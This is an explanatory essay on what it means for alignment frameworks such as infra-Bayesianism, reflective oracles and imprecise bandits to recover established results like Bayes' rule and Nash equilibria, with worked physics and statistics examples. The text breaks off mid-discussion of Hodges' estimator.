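# Exact, asymptotic and structural recovery of established results by alignment frameworks

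## What does it mean for a new framework to recover an old result?

An alignment framework is a mathematical model of learning, belief or choice intended to support claims about safe AI. In infra-Bayesianism, for example, an agent holds a set of probability distributions, where an ordinary Bayesian holds only one, and rates each action by the worst result the set allows. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Singular learning theory studies statistical models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Quantilizers and KL-regularized reinforcement learning both limit how strongly a system pursues a goal. A quantilizer picks at random among the better-scoring actions that a trusted source might take, while a KL-regularized system earns reward but is penalized for drifting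 away from the behaviour it started with.

MATS's *Agent Foundations*, a page from a training programme for alignment researchers, describes the learning-theoretic agenda, which includes infra-Bayesianism, as an attempt at a foundational theory of rational agents with limited computing power. The hope is that such a theory would allow much more precise analysis of threats and remedies. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy's overview of the agenda, describes a hypothetical protocol for an AI that reliably learns its user's values and acts on them. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, motivates theory by pointing out that a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting, for instance when the inputs shift or human oversight fails.

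To recover an established result is to show that a new framework yields it under stated conditions. Papers that introduce these frameworks often include a recovery. For example, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI, an idealized reinforcement-learning agent, from rewards to any continuous utility function. This leads to imprecise probability, which uses sets of distributions instead of single ones. The paper then gives a construction that recovers ordinary von Neumann-Morgenstern expected-utility rationality.

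Researchers rederive accepted results mostly because they lack better tests. KL-regularized training is in everyday use, and singular learning theory makes claims about networks people can train today, but nobody can yet run infra-Bayesianism on the kind of system it is ultimately about. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. They call its recovery of Bayes' rule "an important sanity check" for the formalism and for their code.

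Physicists in search of a quantum theory of gravity are in a similar position. Crowther (2017), in *Inter-theory Relations in Quantum Gravity*, argues that links to established theories matter especially in this field because new data are so scarce. Theorists use these links to guide them as they build a theory and later to help justify it. Crowther calls correspondence a "shortcut to results" because theorists who show that the new theory connects to the old one in the right places do not have to derive every old success from scratch. Crowther admits, however, that experts must judge when the links they have shown are enough to justify assuming the rest.

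The parallel with physics is imperfect. A century of measurements supports general relativity, and a theory that recovers it inherits that support. Bayes' rule is a theorem, but the case for using it as a rule for how agents should think rests on argument, so an alignment framework that recovers it inherits support from those arguments rather than from measurements.

### Kinetic energy, worked through

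The standard illustration comes from special relativity. Newton's formula for the kinetic energy of a body with mass m₀ and speed v is ½m₀v². Einstein's is

T = (γ − 1)m₀c², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. The two look nothing alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* gives the series that connects them:

γ = 1 + ½(v/c)² + ⅜(v/c)⁴ + …

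Subtract 1, multiply by m₀c², and take the Newtonian term out in front:

T = ½m₀v² × (1 + ¾(v/c)² + ⅝(v/c)⁴ + …)

The terms after the 1 in the bracket add up to the relative error, which is the amount by which Einstein's value exceeds Newton's, as a fraction of Newton's. At low speeds, almost all of this error comes from the first correction, ¾(v/c)².

| v/c | Actual excess over ½m₀v² | Estimate from ¾(v/c)² |
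|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0075% | 0.0075% |
| 0.1 | 0.76% | 0.75% |
| 0.5 | 23.8% | 18.8% |
| 0.9 | 220% | 60.8% |

The recovery point is the parameter value, or limiting value, at which the new theory yields the old result. In this example it is v/c = 0. The limit is the value that a quantity approaches as the parameter approaches the recovery point. Here the ratio of Einstein's energy to Newton's approaches 1. The rate is a bound on how fast the remaining error shrinks. Here the error shrinks as (v/c)², so a body moving at a tenth of the speed has a hundredth of the error. For a satellite at 8 kilometres per second, the error is about half a part in a billion.

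At v = 0 both energies are zero, so their ratio is undefined. Relativity therefore approaches Newton's formula for slow bodies but never gives it exactly for a moving one. This isn't a problem, because the rate of convergence is known and an engineer can calculate the old formula's error at any given speed.

The table also shows that agreement in a limit tells us about accuracy only near that limit. The estimate is nearly perfect at a hundredth of the speed of light but badly wrong at nine tenths of it, which we could not have predicted from the limit alone.

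Recovering one formula does not recover the rest of the theory. Hartmann (2002), in *On correspondence*, uses kinetic energy as an example of a law that approximately survives a change of theory, but also reports a counterexample from the philosopher Hans Radder. The equation E = m₀c², which gives a body's energy at rest, does not contain the velocity v, so it is unchanged in the low-speed limit, yet no equation of Newtonian mechanics matches it. Radder (1991), in *Heuristics and the generalized correspondence principle*, concludes that correspondence holds only for certain parts of the theories involved. A claim of recovery should therefore specify which result is recovered.

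### Exact, asymptotic and structural recovery

Write R for the old result and F for what the new framework gives. Recovery is exact when setting a parameter θ of the framework, or sending it to a limit, gives the old result itself with no remaining error:

F(θ₀) = R, or F(θ) → R as θ → θ₀

For example, an infra-Bayesian agent whose set contains only one probability distribution is an ordinary Bayesian agent, because its worst-case expected utility is the expected utility under that distribution.

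The formula has two halves because a framework can reach its recovery point in two ways, and a family of averages shows both. For two positive numbers a and b, take

M(p) = ((aᵖ + bᵖ)/2)^(1/p)

With a = 1 and b = 4, setting p = 1 gives exactly 2.5, the ordinary average. At p = 0 the formula requires dividing by zero, but M(0.1) is 2.049, M(0.01) is 2.005, and as p shrinks the values approach 2, the geometric mean √(1 × 4). So the family contains the ordinary average but approaches the geometric mean only as a limit. Mathematicians usually fill the gap by defining M(0) to be 2. This definition is harmless, but a user who has to work at p = 0.1 can't use it to find the error there.

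Recovery is asymptotic when the framework approaches the old result as a resource such as data or time grows, with some error left at every finite amount:

F(n) → R as n → ∞, with F(n) ≠ R along the way

Laplace's rule for estimating a coin's chance of heads, (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n tosses, approaches the plain observed share k/n in this way. After 70 heads in 100 tosses it gives 0.696 against 0.700, and after 700 in 1,000 it gives 0.6996. (When exactly half the tosses are heads the two agree already, by luck.)

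Exact recovery in a limit and asymptotic recovery have the same mathematical form, but the limit is taken in different variables. Exact recovery uses the model parameter θ, which the user can choose. Asymptotic recovery uses data or time, which are limited. A user who finds the error at p = 0.1 too large can simply set p = 0.01, whereas a user who finds the error after 100 tosses too large has to keep tossing.

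Recovery is structural when the framework's equations have the form of the old result but their quantities need not mean the same things:

F: g(a, b) = 0 and R: g(x, y) = 0, with the same g

A weight on a spring obeys m·x″ + k·x = 0, where x is its distance from rest, and the charge q in a simple electrical circuit obeys L·q″ + q/C = 0. The two equations have the same form, so solving one solves both, but no setting of the circuit will turn charge into distance. Shared form can be very useful, but it can also be easy to find. Hartmann remarks that it is hard to find a theory in physics that does not use the harmonic oscillator, the model both equations describe.

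### Measuring the error that remains

Kinetic energy is a number, so its error is easy to state. Many of the results that alignment frameworks recover are probability distributions, and for those the usual yardstick is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a distribution P measured against a distribution Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence is the average, weighted by P, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

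Let P be a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and Q a fair one. Then D(P‖Q) = 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. This is the average amount each toss adds to the log odds favouring P over Q when P is the coin being tossed, so ten tosses typically multiply those odds by about 40. For a coin with a 51% chance of heads, the divergence from Q is only 0.0002 nats, and telling the two apart takes thousands of tosses.

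The measure depends on direction and can be infinite, which causes trouble for people who think of it as a distance. Measuring the fair coin against the biased one gives 0.51 nats, which differs from the value in the other direction. To see how the measure can be infinite, let Q be an even chance over all 52 playing cards and P an even chance over the 13 hearts. Every heart is four times as likely under P as under Q, so D(P‖Q) is ln 4, about 1.39 nats. But D(Q‖P) is infinite, because spades have positive probability under Q and zero probability under P.

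Convergence is pointwise if every case converges, even at different rates, and uniform if one rate holds for all cases. Suppose a machine has a fault that shows up on each trial with probability p. The chance that n trials all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which goes to zero for every p above zero. For p = 0.5, ten trials bring it down to about 0.001, but for p = 0.0001, a thousand trials leave it at about 0.90. This convergence is only pointwise, because for any fixed number of trials, some fault is rare enough to be missed nearly every time. The gap between Laplace's rule and the observed share shrinks uniformly, since it is never more than 1/(n + 2), however many heads came up.

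Whether a new framework recovers an old result often depends on which cases are included. If the speed of light, c, grows while bodies keep their speeds, the worst error in Newton's kinetic energy for all bodies below some fixed speed shrinks at a single rate. If every speed below c is included, the worst error never shrinks, because some of those speeds are always just under c. Physicists who care about rigour therefore state which kind of convergence they mean. *The Newtonian Limit of Geometrostatics* (2012), a thesis on how relativistic gravity passes over into Newton's, distinguishes pointwise from uniform Newtonian limits. It uses the uniform kind and allows that the preferred notion might depend on the context.

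Rates usually appear in big-O notation. An error is O(1/n) as n grows if, for some constant C, it stays below C/n once n is large enough. The same notation works near zero. Hartmann writes the bracket in the kinetic energy formula as 1 + ¾β² + O(β⁴), where β is v/c. Up to half the speed of light, the O(β⁴) part is smaller than β⁴ itself.

The notation leaves out constant factors, which can mislead. An error of 1000/n is O(1/n), so it shrinks faster than an error of 1/√n. But it is larger until n reaches a million, so the method with the slower rate is more accurate with fewer data points than that.

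### Bohr, Nickles and Radder

Checking new theories against old ones in a limit is usually called Niels Bohr's correspondence principle. In Bohr's 1913 atom, an electron can occupy only certain orbits, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it gives off light when it jumps between them. In classical physics, the frequency of the orbit determines the frequency of the light. By Bohr's energy formula for hydrogen, the light from a jump from orbit 2 to orbit 1 has three times the frequency of the starting orbit. The ratio falls to 1.17 for a jump from orbit 10 to orbit 9, and to 1.015 for a jump from orbit 100 to orbit 99.

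This is exact recovery in a limit by the definitions above, because the orbit number is a property of the atom rather than a consumed resource. As with asymptotic recovery, some error remains in every actual case, because every actual atom has a finite orbit number.

Textbooks now present Bohr's correspondence principle as a general requirement that quantum mechanics recover classical predictions in a limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bohr's Correspondence Principle*, Bohr scholars agree that he never meant this, though they disagree about what he did mean. On one reading, the principle is a rule about which quantum jumps can happen, for small orbit numbers as well as large ones. When the physicist Léon Rosenfeld suggested the textbook version to him, Bohr protested that agreement in the limit was no principle, just "an obvious requirement for the theory". The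 philosopher Heinz Post later generalized the textbook version into a requirement for every new theory.

Philosophers and physicists also use "reduction" in opposite directions. Philosophers say that Newtonian mechanics reduces to relativity, because relativity explains it, while physicists say that relativity reduces to Newtonian mechanics at low speeds. Thomas Nickles argued in 1973 that these uses refer to two different relations. In reduction₁, as he called it, one theory's laws follow logically from another's, with "bridge laws" connecting their vocabularies where they differ, and the purpose is explanation. In reduction₂, limits, approximations or other operations turn one theory into the other, which helps theorists build the new theory and accounts for the success of the old one. All the recoveries defined above by a limit are related to reduction₂.

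The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a sharper version of reduction₂ from Patricia Palacios. A quantity of the old theory must be the limit of a quantity of the new one, and taking the limit must make physical sense. Exact recovery as defined here has no such second condition, so it is the weaker claim. The condition has real work to do. Sending v/c to zero by considering slower and slower bodies makes obvious sense, while doing it by letting the speed of light go to infinity changes a constant of nature, although the algebra is identical. One can put the same question to a parameter in a model of an agent: is there anything a designer could do to a real system that would amount to sending it there? (In some cases, singular limits, the behaviour at the limit also differs from the behaviour on the way to it.)

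Radder's division comes from the history of Bohr's correspondence principle. Up to about 1915, on Radder's account, the correspondence between classical and quantum theory was numerical, meaning that certain quantities had the same values in both. From 1916 to 1922 it was conceptual as well, because physicists took the same notions of orbit and frequency to underlie both theories. From 1923 they abandoned the orbits but kept the equations, and the correspondence became formal, consisting of mathematical identity or substitution between terms.

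Radder's formal correspondence is close to structural recovery. Numerical correspondence includes both exact and asymptotic recovery, because it requires the values to agree but does not specify whether they do so at a setting, in a limit or only with more data. It also extends beyond them. Hartmann's example is the spectrum of hydrogen, for which Bohr's model and modern quantum mechanics give (nearly) the same numbers from very different assumptions. No parameter turns one calculation into the other, so the case does not fit comfortably into any of the three grades. Agreement in form also does not guarantee agreement in numbers. Hartmann points out that two theories can share a mathematical structure so far removed from measurement that the new theory must still be shown to reproduce the old one's empirical success.

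Conceptual correspondence cuts across the other distinctions, so it has no grade of its own. When the infra-Bayesian set shrinks to one member, that member is an ordinary Bayesian probability distribution, so the concept survives along with the values. This is less clear for kinetic energy. The relativistic values converge to the Newtonian ones, but philosophers often cite "mass" as a word whose meaning shifted between Newton and Einstein. Radder concludes from quantum mechanics and other episodes in the history of science that correspondence between theories is mainly formal and empirical, not conceptual. An exact recovery can therefore leave open whether the old words keep their old meanings.

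## What does an exact recovery show?

An infra-Bayesian agent with only one probability distribution in its set chooses as a Bayesian would. This result covers only how the agent acts on its beliefs. Bayes' rule describes how beliefs should change after an observation, and an infra-Bayesian agent updates its beliefs by a different rule, which keeps information a Bayesian discards. A short calculation shows that the two rules agree for a single distribution and why they differ for larger sets.

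### Sets of beliefs, with scales and offsets

An agent faces Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, when it has no good grounds for assigning probabilities. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and each bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn has the right colour. People usually value red and black equally within each urn, but they pay less for either bet on the unknown urn. A set of probabilities can explain this, but a single probability of red can't, because a Bayesian's values for the two bets on an urn must add up to $100. For example, someone who thinks the chance of red in the unknown urn could be anything from 30% to 70%, and who prices each bet by its worst case, will pay up to $30 for either bet.

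Infra-Bayesianism uses sets of a slightly richer object. An a-measure (short for affine measure) is a pair (λμ, b), in which μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset, an amount of value that the agent counts whatever happens from now on. Neither λ nor b is negative. The a-measure gives a payoff function f the value

a(f) = λ·μ(f) + b

where μ(f) is the expected value of f under μ. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that meets some regularity conditions. Its value for f is the lowest value that any member gives, and the agent picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest. The regularity condition that matters here is normalization: a payoff of 0 everywhere must be worth 0, and a payoff of 1 everywhere must be worth 1.

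Aryal and colleagues distinguish two ways for an agent to combine hypotheses. In a classical mixture, the agent averages them using prior weights, as a Bayesian does. In a Knightian mixture, the agent puts them in a set without weights and judges each option by the hypothesis under which it does worst.

### From the raw update to Bayes' rule

Suppose the agent observes an event L. Write L = 1 for histories that fit the observation and L = 0 for the rest, and let g be the payoff that the agent's policy would have earned on the histories that are now impossible. The raw update is

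(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

The measure loses its weight outside L, and the offset gains the value the agent had expected to get there, whereas a Bayesian agent would discard that value.

Now take a set with one a-measure. After the raw update, a payoff f on the surviving histories is worth

V(f) = λμ(Lf) + B, where B = b + λμ((1 − L)g)

B does not depend on f. A payoff of 0 is therefore worth V(0) = B, and a payoff of 1 is worth V(1) = λμ(L) + B. To restore normalization, the agent subtracts V(0) from every value and divides by V(1) − V(0):

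(V(f) − V(0)) / (V(1) − V(0)) = λμ(Lf) / λμ(L) = μ(Lf) / μ(L)

The right-hand side is the ordinary conditional expectation of f given L. The subtraction removes B, including the old offset and all dependence on g, and λ cancels in the fraction. If f is 1 on some event A and 0 elsewhere, the formula becomes μ(A and L)/μ(L), the textbook definition of conditional probability. The formula is undefined only when the observation had probability zero, where the textbook definition is also undefined, or when λ is zero, which means the agent had nothing at stake.

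The same algebra gives Bayes' rule for competing hypotheses. If μ is a classical mixture of distributions μᵢ with weights wᵢ, conditioning μ on L gives hypothesis i the weight wᵢμᵢ(L)/Σⱼwⱼμⱼ(L), which is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all hypotheses. Under the previous section's definitions, this is the simplest kind of exact recovery, because the agent reaches the recovery point by a setting, without taking a limit.

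### Why the offset stops cancelling

An agent has two distributions, μ₁ and μ₂, over three outcomes, x, y and z. Their probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 under μ₁, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 under μ₂. The agent learns that z did not happen and wants to value a bet that pays 1 on x and 0 on y. Conditioning each distribution separately gives the bet a value of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 under μ₁ and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 under μ₂.

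Now put both distributions in one set, each with scale 1 and offset 0. (The formal definition also requires the mixtures between them, but those never lower the minimum.) Suppose the agent's policy would have earned 0.5 on z. The raw update then gives these values:

| Payoff on x and y | Value under μ₁ | Value under μ₂ | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 on both | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| the bet on x | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
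| 1 on both | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Normalizing the bet gives (0.40 − 0.10)/(0.70 − 0.10) = 0.5. The 0.40 comes from μ₁, whose own offset is 0.30, but the agent subtracts only 0.10, because for a payoff of 0 the worst member is μ₂. With one a-measure, the offset that goes in is always the offset that comes out. With two, the minimum can fall on different members for different payoffs, so part of the offset stays behind, and the value of the bet comes to depend on what the agent would have earned on an outcome that did not happen:

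| Beliefs before the observation | Bet on x if g = 0 | if g = 0.5 | if g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ₁ alone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Classical mixture, equal weights | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Knightian mixture | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

The rule has this apparent defect by design, so that the agent keeps to the plan it made before the observation. Suppose the agent must choose between the bet on x and a safe payoff of 0.3 on both x and y, where both options pay 0.5 on z. Before the observation, the bet guarantees 0.40 and the safe payoff guarantees 0.34, so the agent plans to bet. If it then conditions each distribution separately and takes the worst result, the bet is worth 0.25 and the safe payoff 0.3. The agent therefore abandons a plan it had good reason to make, even though that plan already took the possible observation into account. Under the infra-Bayesian update, the bet is worth 0.5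 and the safe payoff 0.4, so the agent sticks to its plan. This holds generally, because normalization subtracts the same number from every option's value and divides the results by the same positive number, which preserves their order.

At the recovery point, the framework's rule about offsets adds the same amount to every payoff, so the offsets cancel out. Any other rule that did this would give the same result. This is one reason why a recovery that follows so directly from the definitions lends the framework little support.

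### The agreement in a running agent

Aryal and colleagues checked the agreement in code. They ran a standard Bayesian agent and an infra-Bayesian agent on two-armed Bernoulli bandits, where each arm gives a reward of 1 with a fixed, unknown probability and 0 otherwise. Both agents started from the same grid of equally weighted candidate probabilities, and the infra-Bayesian agent held the whole grid in a single a-measure. The second arm was better in all four environments, by varying margins. The researchers plotted each agent's chance of choosing the second arm and its cumulative regret, the reward it lost by not always pulling the best arm. With matched random seeds, the two agents' curves coincided exactly in every environment.

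Matching the seeds makes this a sensitive test of the code. A wrong likelihood, or a normalization that treated the two arms differently, would probably have changed a choice at some point and split the curves. If the seeds had differed, chance alone would have separated the curves, which could have hidden a small bug.

The test is much weaker for the new parts of the code. With one a-measure there is no minimum to take, so the test cannot reveal a bug in that step. It cannot reveal a bug in the offset either, because the normalization subtracts the offset, whatever its value. Even a normalization that multiplied every value by the same wrong factor would not change the curves, provided the agent always picks the arm with the highest value.

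The result also could not have counted against infra-Bayesianism, because the agreement follows from the definitions in these four environments and in any others. If the curves had differed, the right response would have been to look for a bug.

### Where the two agents differ

The same researchers also ran their agent on problems where its set has more than one member, or where the world responds to its policy. In one, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets each arm's chance of paying at every step, keeping the first arm's chance between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. It does this even if the first arm has paid better for a long time, because past payments don't predict what the mechanism will do next. The Bayesian agents that do worse here have priors concentrated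 on one corner of the allowed range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

The agent also faced Newcomb's problem, in which an open box holds $1 and a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take the closed box alone. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box is worth 10α on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10α, so taking only the closed box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent's choice switched at the same value. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn, but it needed a way to evaluate whole policies because the prediction depends on the policy.

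The trap bandit gives the most informative comparison. One arm pays with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a safe world that is all. In a risky world the better arm is also a trap, which occasionally costs 1,000. The Bayesian agent has a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent puts the safe and risky worlds in a Knightian mixture, but holds ordinary probabilities about the arms within each. The Bayesian figures here are for the version that always takes the action with the highest expected value:

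| Chance that the world is risky | Bayesian's prior for "risky" | Median regret, infra-Bayesian | Median regret, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 |

If the trap springs once in a hundred pulls, each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to regret on average. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret in the risky world then equals one such pull, compared with about 63 for the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior. The Bayesian agent met a catastrophe in 65% of runs, and the infra-Bayesian agent in 4%. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4, so the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 equals 99 such pulls. It avoids the better arm almost throughout to guard against a trap that is rarely there.

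Those differences are real, and which agent someone should prefer depends on how much they trust their prior and how bad the trap is. But neither figure bears on the recovery of Bayes' rule, because both come from an agent with two families of worlds in its set, and the recovery concerns an agent with one. If the framework used a maximum instead of a minimum, the resulting optimistic agent would recover Bayes' rule just as exactly, by the same algebra, and would then enter the traps. The tie at 9.6 in the table isn't a recovery either. The two agents reason differently there but make the same cautious choices, because a Bayesian who is 99% sure of a trap is also cautious.

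### An exact special case with a weaker guarantee

A framework can include an old problem as an exact special case and still give a worse guarantee for it. In a stochastic linear bandit, each arm is a list of D numbers, such as the features of an advertisement, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. The regret after N rounds is the expected reward lost by not knowing the weights. Dani, Hayes and Kakade gave an algorithm whose regret is at most of order D√N, up to logarithmic factors, and proved that no algorithm can improve on that order in general.

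Kosoy generalizes the problem by giving each arm a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. On each round, an adversary can pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set. In one example, a city sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a steady average number of leisure trips, but they split them between the beach and the cinema in no pattern that the city can model. Regret is now the difference between the best reward the agent could have guaranteed if it had known the credal sets and the reward it actually gets.

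The framework reduces to the stochastic linear bandit if the reward is the only outcome and each arm's credal set contains every distribution with that arm's mean reward. The adversary can then change the shape of the reward distribution from round to round, but not its mean. This is exactly the version of the stochastic linear bandit in which only expected rewards must stay fixed.

The guarantee does not. For general imprecise bandits, Kosoy proves an upper bound whose main term, up to logarithms, is of order

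R · S⁻¹ · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N

D_Z is the number of dimensions of the space of hypotheses, and D_W is the number of linear conditions that a hypothesis places on the average outcome. R measures the size of the hypotheses in a suitable norm. S is the sine of an angle that measures how squarely the credal sets cut through the space of outcomes, and it is small when they only graze the edge of that space. In the classical case, D_Z is D, D_W and S are both 1, and R is 2 for the family of arms that Dani, Hayes and Kakade used in their lower bound. The bound then reduces to D²√N, which is a factor of D larger than the known bound of D√N. Kosoy lists closing this gap among the open problems.

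With 20 features, the new bound is 20 times the old one. The number of rounds needed to guarantee an average regret per round below a given level grows as D⁴ under the new bound and as D² under the old one, so with 20 features it is 400 times as large. These bounds don't show that the new algorithm does worse on linear bandits, since its true regret may lie well below the upper bound. Anyone who knows that their problem is a linear bandit can still use the old algorithm with the old guarantee. The weaker guarantee matters to someone who runs the general algorithm because they are unsure, and who would like to know that they lose nothing by doing so if their problem turns out to be a linear bandit.

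Impossibility results carry over to the general setting. An algorithm that handles every imprecise bandit also handles the linear ones, so the classical lower bound applies to it, and no regret bound in Kosoy's parameters can grow more slowly than D_Z√N. Kosoy also proves that some dependence on R and S is unavoidable. In one family of problems with D-dimensional arms, where S may fall to the order of 1/N, regret grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). For D = 21 that is N^0.9, close to the linear regret of an algorithm that learns nothing. In the classical problem R and S are harmless constants, so studying only the recovered case would give no reason to suspect that they matter.

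Specializing the general theory can also improve on earlier results. Imprecise bandits include repeated zero-sum games in which one player does not know the payoffs. Earlier regret bounds for those games grew roughly as √N, and Kosoy obtains growth of order ln N for families of games with a positive gap. A positive gap means roughly that hypotheses recommending different play differ in their predictions by at least some minimum amount. However, the new bound has a large coefficient, the number of entries in the payoff table raised to the power 17/3, which is about 2,600 even for a two-by-two game.

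*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) closes the gap for linear bandits. Its bound grows linearly with the dimension of the hypothesis space, which matches the classical order. The bound covers finite sets of actions and observations of any size, but the paper leaves open whether the algorithm can run in reasonable time.

Reaching this result required a different algorithm. On each round, it forms an estimate of the world and chooses its actions so that regret stays low under every hypothesis that the data could not yet distinguish from the estimate. The estimate comes from a simulated prediction market in which each hypothesis is a bettor. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A true hypothesis would profit steadily from inaccurate odds, but no bettor can hold more than the total wealth, so the odds cannot stay inaccurate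 for long.

One of the bettors in Appel and Kosoy's market, the pessimist, has no counterpart in the classical theory. It profits whenever the odds imply more reward than arrives. It is needed because, with credal sets, an accurate estimate can still persistently overestimate rewards, which cannot happen in ordinary bandits. Suppose the true hypothesis is only that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, the actual average is 0.8, and the estimate is always 0.9. The estimate never conflicts with the hypothesis, yet it is too high every time. The D² therefore came from the first algorithm and its proof, not from imprecise bandits as such, but showing this took new ideas.

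### Nash equilibrium from reflective oracles

Bayes' rule follows from the infra-Bayesian update in a few lines. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) recovers Nash equilibria just as exactly, but from definitions that don't mention them. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player can gain by changing only their own. Game theory normally starts from a list of the players, but Fallenstein and colleagues wanted agents that treat other agents as an ordinary part of the environment.

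Matching Pennies shows the difficulty. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If both are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly, then whatever the outcome, the loser would have won by choosing differently. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes.

A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that takes a program and a number p and reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may itself query the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. Allowing random answers removes the paradoxes. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether it will output 1 more than half the time, then output 1 only if the answer is no. If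 the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the case where a random answer is allowed.

An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, can use the oracle to choose between them. Let u(a) be the utility, between 0 and 1, of what happens if the agent takes action a. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2

This has an average above ½ exactly when action 1 is better in expectation. The agent asks the oracle about this program with p = ½ and takes action 1 if the answer is yes.

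In Matching Pennies, let heads be action 1, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let s and t be the probabilities that the matching player and the other player show heads. The matching player's program outputs 1 with probability t, and the other player's outputs 1 with probability 1 − s. If t were above ½, the oracle would have to answer yes to the matching player, making s = 1. The other player's program would then output 1 with probability 0, so the oracle would have to make t = 0, a contradiction. Assuming t is below ½ leads to a similar contradiction, so t must be ½, and a similar argument shows that s = ½. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and all of its randomness comes from the oracle.

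Fallenstein and colleagues prove this for any finite number of such players. The players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their queries as a reflective oracle must. The "if" half means that agents with a reflective oracle always play some equilibrium. For the "only if" half to be useful, an oracle that answers the players' queries correctly must also be able to answer consistently about every other program. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that it can, using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Every equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs therefore has a reflective oracle that produces it.

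The existence of equilibria, which John Nash proved in 1950, is enough to show that reflective oracles exist only in a restricted case. Fallenstein and colleagues turn a set of n queries into a game with n(2B + 1) players, where B is the most times any of the programs calls the oracle, and read the oracle's answers off an equilibrium of that game. For the self-contradicting program above, this takes three players. The construction works only if the set of queries is finite, the number of calls is bounded, and the programs never query the oracle about anything outside the set. Proving that an oracle exists for all programs at once requires the fixed-point theorem.

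Because the recovery is exact, the agents inherit the old theory's awkward features along with its equilibria. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play, and the definition of a reflective oracle does not favour a good one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, so two of these agents would defect against each other even if they had identical code.

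The result also assumes that each agent has a correct description of the game and of the other agents in it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) relaxes this assumption for repeated games. Its players are Bayesians who must learn how the others play, starting from priors that give positive probability to the others' true strategies. As the rounds go by, they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategies.

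## What does a recovery in the limit of more data or time promise about finite cases?

Bayesian players who learn one another's strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium as a repeated game goes on. This is an asymptotic recovery, which alone doesn't establish whether they need a hundred rounds or more than any game will have. Whether we can calculate the number of rounds depends on the kind of convergence rate that comes with the limit.

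Let N(θ, ε) be the amount of data or time after which the error stays below ε when the truth is θ. If a framework converges at all, this number exists for every θ and every ε above zero. Asymptotic recoveries come in three strengths, depending on what else we can know about it:

- With a uniform rate, one formula bounds N for every θ at once. For example, 98 tosses bring the gap between Laplace's rule and the observed share of heads down to 0.01 or less for any coin.
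- With a rate that depends on the truth, we could calculate N if we knew θ. In the earlier example of the faulty machine, a 95% chance of catching the fault takes 5 trials if p = 0.5 and about 30,000 if p = 0.0001. But a tester who is still looking for the fault doesn't know how often it shows up.
- With no computable rate, N exists, but no program can calculate a bound on it, even from a complete description of the case.

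Only a uniform rate tells a user in advance how much data is enough.

### Hodges' estimator

Suppose n independent measurements come from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1. The usual estimate of θ is the sample mean, whose expected squared error is 1/n for every θ. Joseph Hodges found a rule that seems to improve on it. The rule returns the sample mean when its absolute value is above n^(−1/4) and returns 0 otherwise.

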